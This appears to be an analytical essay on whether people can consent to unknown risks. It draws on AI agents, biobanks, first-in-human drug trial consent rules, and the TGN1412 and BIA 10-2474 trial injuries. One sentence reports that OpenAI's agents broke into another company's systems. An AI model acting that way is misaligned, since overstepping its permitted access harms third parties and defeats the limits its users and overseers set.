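The claim that nobody can understand an unidentified risk is ambiguous. It is true of a particular harm that no one has thought of, but the woman letting her spare room can still understand that her list of worries may be incomplete. She can also know why, since she has never let a room before and has met the lodger only once. She may even have a rough idea of how bad the harms missing from her list could be, because the lodger will have a key to the house but no access to her savings.

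A person's consent to an unknown risk counts for more when the possible harm is limited. Suppose a stallholder at a village fair sells sealed boxes for £2 each from the stock of a toyshop that closed 30 years ago. Nobody knows what is in them, and each may hold a prize or something unpleasant. The buyer can reasonably assume that the worst outcome is a fright or a stained shirt, so if ink squirts over her, she has little to complain of, even though nobody mentioned ink. Now suppose the boxes come from the storeroom of a disused chemical works. She understands just as well that nobody knows the contents, but her agreement no longer seems enough to excuse the stallholder, because there is no longer a limit on how bad the contents could be.

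The sceptic will reply that the toyshop box is not an unknown risk, because the buyer knows the range of outcomes and is deciding under uncertainty. With the boxes from the chemical works, she doesn't know the range, so she cannot consent. This is a fair point, but the sceptic is then accepting that the buyer could consent to the risk of the ink without being able to describe it. Similarly, a patient who accepts a risk of infection does not know which infection she might get. If knowing a rough range is enough, people can consent to many harms that nobody has described in detail.

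The objection that somebody has to establish the limit is harder to answer. An estimate of the worst case can leave things out, just as a list of side effects can. With software, a user can set some limits herself by controlling what the model can reach, even if she doesn't know how it works. If Ines gives the agent copies of her photographs and no access to the originals, she loses only copies if it deletes them by mistake. The agent could still send those copies to a stranger if it can use her email. Barriers can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

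People can understand an unknown risk in part if they know why it is unknown. A product that 50 people have used for a week and one that ten million people have used for five years may both have undiscovered faults, but a buyer would be foolish to treat them alike. The sceptic may also doubt that anyone can weigh the bare statement that something else may go wrong, since it applies equally to a toaster and a nuclear power station. Whether people understand enough to consent depends largely on what they know about the testing and the limits on the damage.

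### A product that its maker never tested

Suppose a man buys an app to control his boiler, and before it will run he has to tick a box accepting that it may carry unknown risks. In one case, the maker tested the app in a hundred houses over two winters, and it later develops a fault that appeared in none of them. In another, the maker put the app on sale without ever connecting it to a boiler. The man reads the same sentence and ticks the same box in both cases. His tick plausibly excuses the maker to some extent if the maker looked for faults before selling the app, but hardly at all if it didn't.

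Manson and O'Neill's idea of a waiver explains this. By ticking the box, the man gives up some of his complaints about faults that remain after a decent effort to find them, but he keeps his claim to that effort, because nothing in the sentence suggested that the maker was asking him to give it up. The law has its own rules about how much testing a maker owes.

The maker could instead tell the truth and ask him to accept an app that nobody had tested. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that this would not be enough in medicine. Informed consent, they write, "cannot legitimize lax evidentiary standards", so they want evidence that an AI tool is safe, effective and fair before anyone asks which of its uses patients should decide on for themselves. A patient would want to know that her doctor was relying on a diagnostic tool with no evidence of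 accuracy, but the patient's consent does not make it acceptable to use a tool that the doctor has credible reason to believe is faulty.

Their argument rests on what health systems owe their patients, who are often ill and may have nowhere else to go. A programmer who downloads a friend's unfinished boiler app, after reading that nobody has tested it, is free to refuse it and knows enough to keep her old thermostat as a backup. It would be odd to say that she cannot consent to the risk of a weekend without heating. A company selling to millions of people cannot assume that its customers have the same freedom and knowledge.

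The untested app is still poor evidence for the sceptic's view. Consent fails in that case because the maker neglected its duty to test the app, which does not show that consent fails whenever something is unknown.

### When other people share the risk

An explorer walks into an unmapped valley. She does not know what lives there or whether she can get out before winter, but nobody would say that she has no right to go until she knows more. She is taking a risk rather than consenting to one, because nobody is asking to do anything to her. If she brings porters who believe that the route is well known, or carries measles to the people who live in the valley, her willingness is no longer enough to justify the trip, because other people now bear the risk.

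The user of an experimental AI agent is in some ways like an explorer, since both accept risks that nobody can yet describe. But a company built the agent and charges for its use, and the agent usually exposes other people to risk too. An agent with access to an inbox can forward messages from the user's sister, client or landlord, none of whom accepted any terms.

Spector-Bagdady and London draw a similar distinction within hospitals. A patient can decide whether to use a mental-health chatbot before a therapy appointment. But neither she nor her clinician can usually opt out of software that checks medical records and warns staff when someone is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Spector-Bagdady and London cite Schuck's view that a person's right to decide is stronger the more private the choice is and the less it directly affects others. Telling patients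 about the sepsis warnings does not lower the standard of accuracy the software must meet.

In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Hansson argues that individual consent is poorly suited to shared risks. Attempts to extend it from medicine to engineering and land-use planning have failed, he argues, partly because planners cannot say precisely whom a project will affect. Requiring everyone's consent also gives each person a veto, so one villager could stop a dam for everyone, whereas a patient who refuses an operation stops only her own. If each of 500 villagers independently has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

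Hansson's most important objection is that consent comes too late. It lets people accept or reject an option that others have already worked out, but people who share a risk need a say in what the options are. He proposes instead that exposing a person to such a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's conditions for experimental technology also go beyond individual consent to include approval by democratically legitimate bodies.

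The veto problem arises even when the risk is known, as with dams whose dangers engineers understand well. Ignorance makes it worse, because if nobody knows how a system might fail, nobody can list the people the failure would hurt, let alone ask them. Yampolskiy's complaint on behalf of humanity is stronger when he argues that billions of people have not given permission than when he argues from what any one of them could understand.

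### Broad consent in biobanks

Biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health data for research, are the closest established precedent. Many of the studies that will use a sample do not exist when the donor gives it. Some biobanks therefore ask for broad consent, which is permission for a wide range of future research, usually with ethical oversight and a right to withdraw. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 volunteers this way between 2006 and 2010.

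US federal research rules, revised in 2017, allow broad consent for storing identifiable samples and using them in later studies. Researchers must describe the types of research that may take place. In most cases they must also disclose what the donor will not know, by telling her that she will not hear the details of particular studies and that she might have refused some of them if she had.

*On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (2025) acknowledges that broad consent is more efficient, but warns that it can undermine people's autonomy by telling them too little about future uses. In the 1990s, for example, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who had high rates of diabetes and understood that the research was about that disease. The consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers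 later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples. Members of the tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the blood. The later studies did not physically harm the donors, so a warning that listed only physical risks, such as a bruised arm, would have been accurate but would have left out the uses they objected to.

In the abstract of a seminar at Oxford, Sawai argues that informed consent cannot fully justify research on donated material when neither donors nor experts can foresee all its uses or tell which will raise serious moral questions. He is concerned with material that scientists may turn into organoids, which are small organ-like structures grown from stem cells, or into models of embryos. Consent still shows that the donor is willing and helps to prevent coercion. But in Sawai's view it does not amount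 to genuine authorisation, so the justification has to come largely from the institutions that hold the material. They need public criteria for acceptable research, independent oversight, and ways for donors to help govern the research.

The same difficulty arises when people give AI developers their data. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a voice actor who records for a system that will narrate audiobooks. The resulting model could also use his voice to endorse a politician or give financial advice. They call this the scope problem. It also applies to what a company can infer from people's data, as when the American retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins and unscented products to work out which customers were pregnant.

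One proposed remedy is dynamic consent, which means asking people again as the uses change. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?*, a blog post on the same argument, describes permission that changes with the system's capabilities. Sawai denies that dynamic consent solves the problem, because the ignorance is inherent in frontier research. He is right about the moment of donation, but a researcher who is about to start a study of schizophrenia can say so, and asking again then would have spared the Havasupai considerable harm.

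*AI, Radical Ignorance* is more hopeful about consent than Sawai is. It argues that imperfectly informed consent can be valid if institutions protect the person's autonomy, and that this explains why radical ignorance undermines consent in some settings but not others. Both positions rely heavily on institutions, but they differ over whether good institutions make the consent valid or must make up for its weakness. The difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to give blood. It matters more if the institution fails her, because on Sawai's view the institution cannot then defend itself by pointing to her signature.

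An AI user has less protection than a typical biobank donor. When a donor withdraws, the biobank can destroy her sample, although it cannot undo finished studies. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that removing the influence of one person's data from a trained model is very difficult, and may be impossible at a large scale. The user of an agent can cancel her subscription, but she can't recall an email it has already sent. She also exposes her own files, money and reputation to the system every day, whereas the donor mainly worries about what others will do with something she gave away.

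### When consent to an unknown risk makes a difference

Consent to an unknown risk seems at least partly valid if the person knows that the list of risks is incomplete and why. The developer must have searched reasonably for risks, and there should be a credible limit on what the person can lose. She also needs to be able to refuse without giving up something essential, and to stop later. The risk should fall mainly on her, or on people who have had their own say. Volunteers in first-in-human drug trials already consent under roughly these conditions.

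Ines could meet these conditions for the new camera format. The company would have to tell her that it had tried the agent only on photographs from existing cameras and did not know how the agent would handle other files. She would work on copies and check the results. If the agent then ruined the copies, she would lose an afternoon to a fault that nobody had described, but she could hardly say that the company had exposed her to it without her permission.

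A sceptic would still say that Ines consented to the arrangement but not to the loss, so the company owes her compensation for the afternoon. A defender of consent could agree, because permission to expose someone to a risk does not settle who pays for the damage. But the defender would add that consent to surgery works the same way. They would disagree more sharply if Ines had no copies, or if nobody could say how far the damage might spread. In those cases, the sceptic thinks her agreement gives the company no permission at all. The defender thinks a competent adult may take even that gamble with her own property, provided the company has looked for the dangers and admits how little it found out.

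## What first-in-human trials tell volunteers about unforeseeable risks

People who volunteer for the first human test of a drug accept risks that nobody can yet list. Unlike most users of a new AI agent, they do so under detailed rules about what researchers must tell them. American researchers have included statements about unforeseeable risks in consent forms for decades, so there is some evidence of how volunteers interpret them.

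### What a first trial is for

A first-in-human trial mainly tests whether a drug is safe and at what dose. Typically, a small group takes a low dose and, if nobody is seriously harmed, another group takes a higher one. The people in the first group may get too little of the drug to benefit even if it works. In *Nanomedicine First-in-Human Research*, the bioethicist Nancy King (2012) accepts that such trials may also look for early signs of benefit, but only as a secondary goal.

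The volunteers are usually patients with advanced disease when the drug is for cancer, but for many other drugs they are healthy people who take part for money. Most of the harm to healthy volunteers is minor, such as headaches, stomach trouble or a change in liver function that soon clears up. However, two drugs, TGN1412 in 2006 and BIA 10-2474 in 2016, seriously injured healthy volunteers.

Before the trial, researchers usually test the drug on cells and animals. King calls the available animal models "imperfect at best", and many diseases have no reasonably good one. Researchers may therefore start a trial without knowing how the drug's effects in people change with the dose, where in the body it goes or whether it builds up there. Species differ in how they break down chemicals. Dogs clear theobromine, a stimulant in chocolate, much more slowly than people do, so a chocolate bar that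 is safe for a child can poison a small dog. Animals also cannot report symptoms such as headaches.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants drug developers to rely less on animal studies. It has published draft guidance on choosing the first human dose with a computer model of how the drug acts on the body, instead of animal toxicology. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) lists two further drafts that would cut animal studies, one for monoclonal antibodies and one for certain cancer drugs. Much of this belongs to Operation TrialBlazer, a government programme announced in June 2026 to speed up early trials. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026) describes most of the programme as proposals, non-binding drafts and voluntary pilots. If the changes go ahead, a warning about liver damage may rest on a model's prediction instead of results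 in monkeys. The model may well predict better, but a volunteer would want to know which kind of evidence the warning is based on.

### What the US rules require

Two sets of rules govern consent to research in the United States. The Common Rule covers research that federal departments carry out or pay for. The FDA has its own rule for trials of the products it regulates, and a drug company that pays for its own trial usually has to follow only the FDA's.

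The Common Rule requires researchers to describe "any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts" to every volunteer. "When appropriate", they must also state that the treatment may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable" and promise to pass on significant new findings that might affect the volunteer's willingness to continue. These requirements are in paragraphs (b)(2), (c)(1) and (c)(5) of the revised rule (*45 CFR § 46.116*, 2019). King's paper uses the older numbers (a)(2), (b)(1) and (b)(5). FDA's rule has nearly the same wording under those same numbers in section 50.25 (eCFR, *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*).

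The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" arguably covers both known risks and risks that researchers could have found but did not look for, such as a harm that an obvious but skipped animal test would have revealed. But the clause on unforeseeable risks only requires researchers to state that such risks may exist, not to explain why they know so little or how bad the harm could be.

Both rules forbid any wording in the consent form that makes a volunteer waive her legal rights, or appear to, or that releases the researchers from liability for negligence. Her signature therefore doesn't excuse the researchers' carelessness, and like the man with the boiler app, she is still entitled to a decent search for faults.

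Since its revision, the Common Rule has also required researchers to provide the information that a reasonable person would want. The consent form must begin with a short presentation of the "key information" most likely to help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part. The rule does not specify what that information is. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the Common Rule, issued draft guidance titled *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* on 1 March 2024, according to its *2024 Announcements & News Releases* (2024). The office still listed the guidance as a draft in July 2026.

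As of June 2026, FDA's rule did not require consent forms to begin with key information. *FDA issues final guidance on obtaining informed consent*, from RAPS, reported that FDA's 2023 guidance left alignment with the revised Common Rule to a separate effort. In September 2025, FDA adopted *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice*, an international standard for running trials, as final guidance. But guidance does not amend a regulation, and FDA last amended its list of consent elements in 2011. A company testing a new drug with its own money can therefore follow FDA's rule without saying at the front of the form that the drug is new.

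### King's case against the standard clause

According to King, "everybody" adds the same sentence to the risks section: "Some risks of harm may be unforeseeable." The sentence applies to any drug, so a volunteer can't learn from it how well the researchers understand the one she is being offered.

King warns that adding detail to a consent form can also mislead volunteers. She describes a danger of "information seduction", in which the sheer amount of information gives false reassurance about what nobody can predict. If a form lists 43 side effects in order of frequency, a reader may take the careful counting as a sign that the list is complete, even though every number came from rats. King thinks researchers and ethics boards can be misled as easily as volunteers. Shortening the form doesn't help either, because what remains is boilerplate.

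She recommends that researchers admit the uncertainty and add a few clear facts specific to the study. They should explain whether they expect a harm because of theory, animal results or experience with a similar treatment. They should also promise to minimise harm, and describe how staff will watch for problems and respond to them. For an imaginary arthritis drug, the form might read: "Nobody has taken this drug before. At high doses it inflamed the livers of rats, which recovered when the dosing stopped, but people may react differently or have problems that rats did not. Staff will test your blood every four hours and stop the drug if your liver results pass a set limit."

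King applies the same approach to harms that reach other people or appear late. In gene-transfer research, which puts new genetic material into patients' cells, a patient may shed the virus that carries the gene and expose her family to it. In some patients, the inserted gene later led to cancer. Volunteers therefore need to know why researchers want to keep examining them for years. King adds that researchers often lose touch with volunteers for reasons a consent form can't address, such as a funder that won't pay for the follow-up or a lead scientist who changes jobs.

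Her paper is an argument by someone who has studied consent forms for many years. It gives no count to support "everybody", and it does not test whether volunteers understand her version better, which would require experiments with rewritten forms.

### Whether the trial is ready

King also asks how much of the problem disclosure should have to solve. Before anyone asks a volunteer for consent, an ethics board must decide that the risks are reasonable and that the researchers have reduced them as far as they can. She thinks boards have too little guidance on this decision, particularly for new technologies, where the properties expected to bring benefits may also create the unknown risks. Boards that did this well would send researchers back to look for risks they had not yet looked for before anyone wrote a consent form.

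Yarborough (2019), in *Rescuing Informed Consent*, trusts the boards less. He argues that they routinely approve early trials based on unreliable laboratory and animal research, including false positives, and he does not expect this to change soon. He agrees that such trials should not start, but since they do, he wants boards to use the key-information requirement to make researchers disclose how good the earlier research was and how likely the trial is to succeed.

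Yarborough blames the rules for the omission. The required elements focus on what will happen to the volunteer's body, so a form can list every procedure and physical risk and still leave out that the case for the trial is weak. He contrasts them with the Nuremberg Code, the statement on human experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. The Code requires volunteers to know enough about the "elements of the subject matter" to make an enlightened decision.

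It is odd to ask a patient to spot weaknesses that a board of specialists has overlooked or tolerated, and Yarborough himself calls informed consent a flawed tool. But the disclosure could improve the research before any patient reads it, because a researcher who has to write "we tested this on 12 mice and nobody has repeated the experiment" may decide to repeat the experiment. King also thinks preparing a form can make investigators reflect on their own study.

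### Where the forms mention that a drug is new

The most basic fact about a first-in-human trial is that nobody has taken the drug before. *Improving oncology first-in-human and Window of opportunity informed consent forms* (Avinger, Sibold and colleagues, 2023) examined where this fact appeared in the consent forms for 20 trials at a cancer centre in Atlanta. It was in the risks section of nineteen forms, and one form left it out. Only five of the nineteen also included it in the purpose section.

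They then interviewed 17 patients who had joined such trials. Fifteen wanted to read within the first few pages that the drug was new to humans, and 14 wanted this in the explanation of the study's purpose. Only ten understood that they were in a first-in-human trial, which was the main reason its risks were so uncertain.

The study cannot show that the position of the sentence caused the misunderstanding. The sample was small and came from one centre, and the researchers approached only patients who had already agreed to a trial, so they would have missed anyone who noticed the sentence and decided not to join. Still, Avinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that people read the first two sections of a form most thoroughly. Moving one sentence to the front takes little effort and makes the later warning about unforeseeable risks easier to understand.

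The patients wanted less to read, but fourteen also thought the form should include results from animals or other laboratory work, and ten wanted to know which side effects the animals had suffered. Eighteen of the 20 forms already listed such effects. Four patients also wanted a description of the drug's particular benefit instead of the usual statement that it may or may not help.

### Mistaking the trial for treatment

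A patient may know that a drug is new and still misunderstand why researchers are giving it to her. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues identified the "therapeutic misconception" about 40 years ago, the tendency to see research as treatment, blur the line between them, or expect unreasonable benefit from an experimental drug. King points out that researchers and ethics boards share this misconception.

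The misconception makes an unknown risk look smaller than it is. In ordinary treatment, a doctor chooses the dose she thinks is best for the patient, but in a dose-escalation trial, the dose may depend on which group the patient joined. A patient who thinks her doctor chose the dose for her will probably also assume that someone has judged the risks worth taking in her case.

King expects the misconception to be more common in first-in-human trials that enrol patients. These patients have often run out of good treatments, and everyone involved hopes the new drug will work where the old ones failed. The wording of the consent form can encourage this hope. For example, "The purpose of this research is to develop a new treatment" describes a programme that may take ten years, but the trial itself may only test whether the drug is safe. King calls most descriptions of benefit vague and uninformative,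 and at worst misleading, drawing on a study she led of consent forms for gene-transfer research, published in 2005.

She recommends describing benefits as carefully as risks. A consent form should explain what the benefit would be, how large and how likely it is, and how long it might last, even if nobody can give exact numbers. For example, it should make clear whether the hoped-for benefit is a cure or only a better blood test result. Researchers should also describe the drug's possible benefit separately from the extras of joining the trial, such as a free medical examination.

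A patient can be hopeful without having a misconception. King imagines a patient who knows that only one person in 100 is likely to benefit and feels confident that she will be that one. She understands the odds, and her optimism may do no harm. King would not automatically exclude even a patient who has the misconception from a trial, particularly if a vague consent form helped to cause it.

### How healthy volunteers fill the gaps

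Healthy volunteers have no illness to treat, so they cannot mistake a trial for treatment. For *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, Fisher, Monahan and Walker (2019) interviewed 178 healthy volunteers at seven US clinics in 2013. Phase I trials are early safety trials, and first-in-human trials are one kind. Nearly half of the volunteers had household incomes below $25,000, and just over half had taken part in at least five trials. They understood short-term side effects and medical procedures fairly well but often had to guess about unknown risks.

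Volunteers drew opposite conclusions even from the fact that a drug was new. Mindy wanted to be in the first group to take a drug, because that group gets the lowest dose. Jesse preferred the second or third group, because by then the consent form lists what happened to the people before him. (Fisher and colleagues changed the names.) Both had a point, and a form could explain in two sentences that the first group faces more uncertainty and later groups take more of the drug.

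Many volunteers worried about effects that might appear years later. Gavin wondered whether a drug for Parkinson's disease could give him the disease in 45 years. Jackie, who had diabetic relatives, had the same fear about a diabetes drug. Wanda was not worried, because she took only one pill in most trials, whereas drug addicts take drugs every day for years. None of the volunteers who ruled out long-term harm gave the consent form as their reason.

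Fisher and colleagues explain that researchers generally need not disclose purely speculative risks, and often should not. As a result, when a consent form mentions no long-term risk, volunteers cannot tell whether the researchers have good reason to expect none or whether nobody knows. Volunteers also wondered about the combined effects of many trials, which no form covers because each deals with a single trial.

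Without better information, the volunteers made up their own rules for judging risk. Sylvester generally turned down any trial that used more than 500 milligrams, although some drugs are dangerous at tiny doses and others are safe at large ones. Becca assumed that a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease of the immune system, would be much like an over-the-counter painkiller. Harry judged risk by the fee and asked himself why anyone would pay him $10,000. Ropes & Gray cite a median payment of $3,070 for a phase I trial with healthy volunteers. Researchers are supposed to pay for time and inconvenience, not for danger, so a high fee may only mean a long stay. But a long stay often means more doses, so Harry's rule had some basis.

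Staff can also undo a warning in conversation. Charlie, a veteran of 60 trials, had read a long list of side effects for his latest one. A staff member told him that the side effects had occurred at higher doses. She added, "You guys aren't going to see anything," though she could not have known whether that was true.

The interviews show how volunteers reason but not how common each kind of reasoning is, and everyone interviewed had already enrolled. They also reveal a problem with King's proposal that forms describe how staff will monitor volunteers and respond to harm, because many of these volunteers already trusted the monitoring too much. Garth, for example, was sure that the clinic would have a drug to counteract any allergic reaction. Frequent blood tests can reveal damage early, but they cannot guarantee that anyone can reverse it. Fisher and colleagues therefore want staff to explain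 the limits of monitoring as well as its purpose. Describing the safeguards without those limits could falsely reassure people, just as a long list of side effects can.

The promise of new information is also limited. Jesse benefited from the results of earlier groups because he had not yet taken the drug. For someone who has already taken it, the standard promise covers only findings made during the research that might affect their willingness to continue. Read literally, it doesn't require anyone to tell Gavin if somebody discovers, long after his trial has ended, that the drug does cause Parkinson's disease.

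## Two first-in-human trials that went wrong: TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474

Both trials seriously injured healthy volunteers, who had read that the drug might carry risks nobody yet knew about. Later inquiries established much of what the companies had known at the time and how much of it they had passed on.

### What TeGenero knew about TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat inflammatory diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. It acted on T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune system's attacks. A T cell normally becomes active only when it recognises its particular target and receives a signal through CD28, a molecule on its surface. TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone, whatever their targets.

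TeGenero was counting on regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells, to make this work against a disease in which the immune system already attacks the body. In rodents, treatment seemed to activate mainly these cells, although most other T cells carry CD28 too. The developers thought the antibody first stimulated T cells of every kind. The ordinary ones then released a chemical that helped to activate the regulatory cells, which brought the others under control. The immunologist Peter Lachmann examined this explanation in a chapter of the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). He thought it should perhaps have suggested some caution, because it required the right balance between the two kinds of cell, and that balance might differ between species.

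If the regulatory cells failed to take control, TGN1412 could cause a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release so many signalling chemicals that organs begin to fail. OKT3, an earlier antibody that activated T cells, had caused this reaction. TeGenero wrote in its brochure for investigators that TGN1412 might do the same and that "appropriate counter-measures must be taken", but it did not specify any.

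Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight without falling ill. At that dose, the levels of two cytokines rose about 18-fold, but two others that strongly promote inflammation did not rise, and the investigators did not consider the results very important. They planned to give the first volunteers 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

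Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, approved the trial in January 2006. The local ethics committee asked for an immunologist's opinion and received three opinions. Only one, written on TeGenero's notepaper, directly addressed the trial's design. It described the risk of a cytokine reaction as low, although it could not be "completely excluded", and promised close monitoring. The committee approved the trial in February.

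### What the London volunteers read

The research company Parexel ran the trial at its unit in Northwick Park Hospital and offered each volunteer £2,000. Volunteers read in the information sheet that the study "may involve risks that are currently unforeseen". They also read that animals had shown no significant side effects, that animal results gave some indication of what to expect in people, and that immunologists had advised on the design to minimise their risks.

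The first version of the sheet, from December 2005, included the terms "cytokine release", "autoimmunity" and "immunosuppression". The ethics committee thought it too technical and asked for a simpler one. The final version, dated 9 February 2006, still listed possible side effects, but less explicitly and without those three terms. It did not mention cytokine storms or that an earlier antibody had caused one. It also did not explain that the drug was meant to act on one kind of T cell and could cause problems if it activated the others.

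Parexel could have simplified the sheet and still included this, for example by writing: "This drug switches on cells of the immune system. Another drug that does this has made people dangerously ill. We think that is unlikely here, but we cannot rule it out."

The sheet also gave no reason for testing the drug on healthy people instead of patients. As far as the Royal Statistical Society could tell, the volunteers did not know that six of the first eight would receive the drug and two a placebo. A volunteer who assumed even odds would have underestimated his chance of receiving the drug.

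### The reaction on 13 March 2006

Parexel's staff gave the first infusion at 8:00 and another every ten minutes. By 9:00, six men had received the drug. Symptoms began one to two hours after dosing, so staff could see little or no sign of harm in the first man before they dosed the sixth. By midnight, Northwick Park Hospital had admitted all six for intensive care. Doctors apparently took some hours to recognise a cytokine storm. Some of the men suffered long-term harm, and TeGenero later declared bankruptcy.

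The MHRA found no fault in how the drug had been made or given, and regulators called the reaction unpredicted. MHRA officials also thought the trial's design was fairly typical. Records that the Royal Statistical Society later obtained support them on the size of the first group. Among 34 first-in-human trials in healthy volunteers that compared a drug with a placebo or other control, the median first group had eight people, six of whom received the drug.

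The word "unpredicted" is partly fair. TeGenero had foreseen the kind of reaction, but nobody had predicted that so small a dose would cause it in every man who received the drug. Lachmann himself called it unexpected. He could find no measurement of how strongly the antibody bound to CD28 in people or in monkeys, though laboratories can easily test this. But he doubted that adjusting the dose for binding strength would have made enough difference.

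Tests on cells could also have misled the company. In November 2006, scientists reported that the antibody activated T cells in the laboratory only when it was fixed in place, so a test with the antibody floating free might have shown no activation. This is some evidence that the men's extreme sensitivity was unforeseeable. But the Royal Statistical Society suggested that the root cause may have been a failure to investigate why the antibody seemed to favour regulatory cells. TeGenero could have seen that question before the trial, and the treatment made sense only if there was a good answer to it. The sensitivity therefore looks more like an unsought risk than an unforeseeable one, although reasonable tests might not have revealed it.

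The possibility of a cytokine storm is easier to classify. It was undisclosed, because TeGenero knew of it and did not name it to the volunteers. The warning about "currently unforeseen" risks was therefore wrong for this reaction. Even a small chance of intensive care matters to a healthy man who can expect no medical benefit, and whoever wrote the first version had evidently thought cytokine release worth mentioning. Both points weaken the defence the company could offer, that it thought the risk low and that doctors may leave out trivial risks.

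### BIA 10-2474 and the step to 50 milligrams

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that resembles the active compounds in cannabis. Bial suggested uses including anxiety, chronic pain, cancer and osteoporosis. It hired Biotrial, a French research company, to run the drug's first human trial, in Rennes.

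After the BIA 10-2474 trial went wrong, the French health minister asked IGAS, the government's inspectorate for social affairs, to investigate. Its report, *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), did not fault the decision to authorise the trial. Bial had tested the drug on four animal species when the rules required only two. Several dogs had died, but experts did not connect their lung damage with what later happened to the volunteers. A very small number of animals had lesions in the central nervous system, which were hard to interpret even in hindsight.

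The trial began in July 2015 with single doses, which rose to 100 milligrams without serious harm. New groups of eight, six on the drug and two on a placebo, then took a daily dose for ten days. The daily dose doubled with each group, from 2.5 milligrams to 20. In the 10-milligram group, two volunteers had trouble with their vision, which the companies' safety committee judged unrelated to the drug. The inspectors thought Biotrial did not have to stop the trial over these symptoms but should have started watching volunteers more closely for neurological problems.

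In January 2016, the next group started on 50 milligrams a day. Bial argued that this was safe. At 10 milligrams, repeated dosing had raised exposure to about 1.7 times that of a single dose. If the same factor applied at 50 milligrams, the exposure would match a single dose of 50 × 1.7 = 85 milligrams, and volunteers had already taken 100 milligrams at once without notable problems. But the factor might rise with the dose. If it reached 2.5, the exposure would match a single dose of 125 milligrams, more than anyone had taken. An expert committee set up by the French medicines agency thought the drug might have built up in this way at doses above about 40 milligrams. Bial disagreed, and the inspectors did not settle the question.

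Bial and Biotrial chose the 50-milligram dose without blood results from the 20-milligram group, although those results would have helped. Volunteers had read that the companies would set each dose after evaluating blood data from the single-dose phase and any earlier groups. Someone starting on 50 milligrams would naturally have assumed that this included the group just before his. The protocol, the trial's official plan, referred to "available" results, and d'Autume and Duhamel accepted that it allowed the companies to go ahead. Bird, Bailey and colleagues, in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, read it as requiring the results first. On either reading, the volunteers apparently did not know that the results were missing, although the companies did.

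The ethics committee had asked to approve new information sheets once the companies had chosen the doses for the later phases. Biotrial declined because its schedule was very tight, and said a doctor would tell volunteers their dose instead. According to a press report that Bird and colleagues cite, the man who later died had told his partner that Biotrial raised the dose because 40 milligrams would not have enough effect. If this account is accurate, the reason he heard was questionable, because the French experts found that as little as 5 milligrams blocked the enzyme completely.

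### The morning of 11 January 2016

On Sunday 10 January, the fifth day of dosing, one man in the 50-milligram group fell ill. Doctors saw him several times during the day, and his symptoms seemed minor and passing. At about 18:30, other volunteers alerted a staff member. The duty doctor found alarming signs and sent him to hospital, where he arrived about an hour after Biotrial requested the transfer. The doctor wrote in the referral letter that the drug might be responsible.

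At about 8:00 the next morning, Biotrial gave the other seven volunteers, five of whom were on the drug, their sixth dose. None of the staff had first asked the hospital how the sick man was. Some told the inspectors that they had expected him back, but the overnight doctor had refused to take him back because Biotrial could not monitor him properly, and had told the morning doctor this at about 7:55.

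Biotrial rang the hospital at about 9:00 and, with Bial, suspended dosing that afternoon. The man died on 17 January. Four other volunteers developed serious neurological problems, and the sixth volunteer given the drug had no symptoms. Nobody can say how much harm the extra dose did. According to Bird and colleagues, a second volunteer already had symptoms on the Sunday.

The information letter said the drug carried risks "still unknown at this stage" and promised volunteers any significant news that might affect their willingness to continue. Before their next dose, nobody told the other seven volunteers about the sick man's condition or asked whether they still agreed to take part. d'Autume and Duhamel judged this a major failing, and judged the same of not asking the hospital for news before continuing.

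Biotrial objected that there was no significant medical news at 8:00, because the man's decline became apparent only after 9:00. It argued that the hospital should have kept it informed, and that no law required new consent after every adverse event. The hospital's records partly support the timing argument. On a standard scale of consciousness from 3 to 15, the man scored 14 at 5:12 and 8 at 9:56, but these scores don't show when he got worse between those times. Still, the hospital had called back a junior neurologist at 7:30 and renewed its request for an urgent brain scan. Biotrial could have learned both facts by phoning the hospital before giving the next dose.

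Biotrial already knew that one of the eight participants had gone to hospital with neurological symptoms, and its own doctor suspected the drug. It did not disclose this risk to the other participants. Biotrial did not know that the man's condition had worsened, but it could have found out by asking. d'Autume and Duhamel concluded that the others should have had a chance to reconsider taking part even if his condition had stayed the same.

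The third major failing was the delay in telling the French medicines agency, which heard nothing until 14 January. The inspectors treated this as less serious than the other two failings and admitted that the rules were unclear. Companies had up to seven days to report a life-threatening reaction but had to report a new safety fact "without delay". The inspectors thought that suspending the drug counted as a new safety fact. An earlier report would have given the agency three more days to protect volunteers in other trials of similar drugs.

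### How foreseeable the injuries in Rennes were

From the inspectors' account, the brain injuries seem to have been largely unforeseeable when the trial began, because experts found no sign of this kind of toxicity in the animal results. But the experts strongly suspected that the drug had acted on something other than its intended enzyme. Bial had run standard tests for such effects on a fairly limited set of other targets, and some experts thought the drug's structure justified a wider search. The risk counts as unsought if a careful company would have searched more widely before anyone was hurt.

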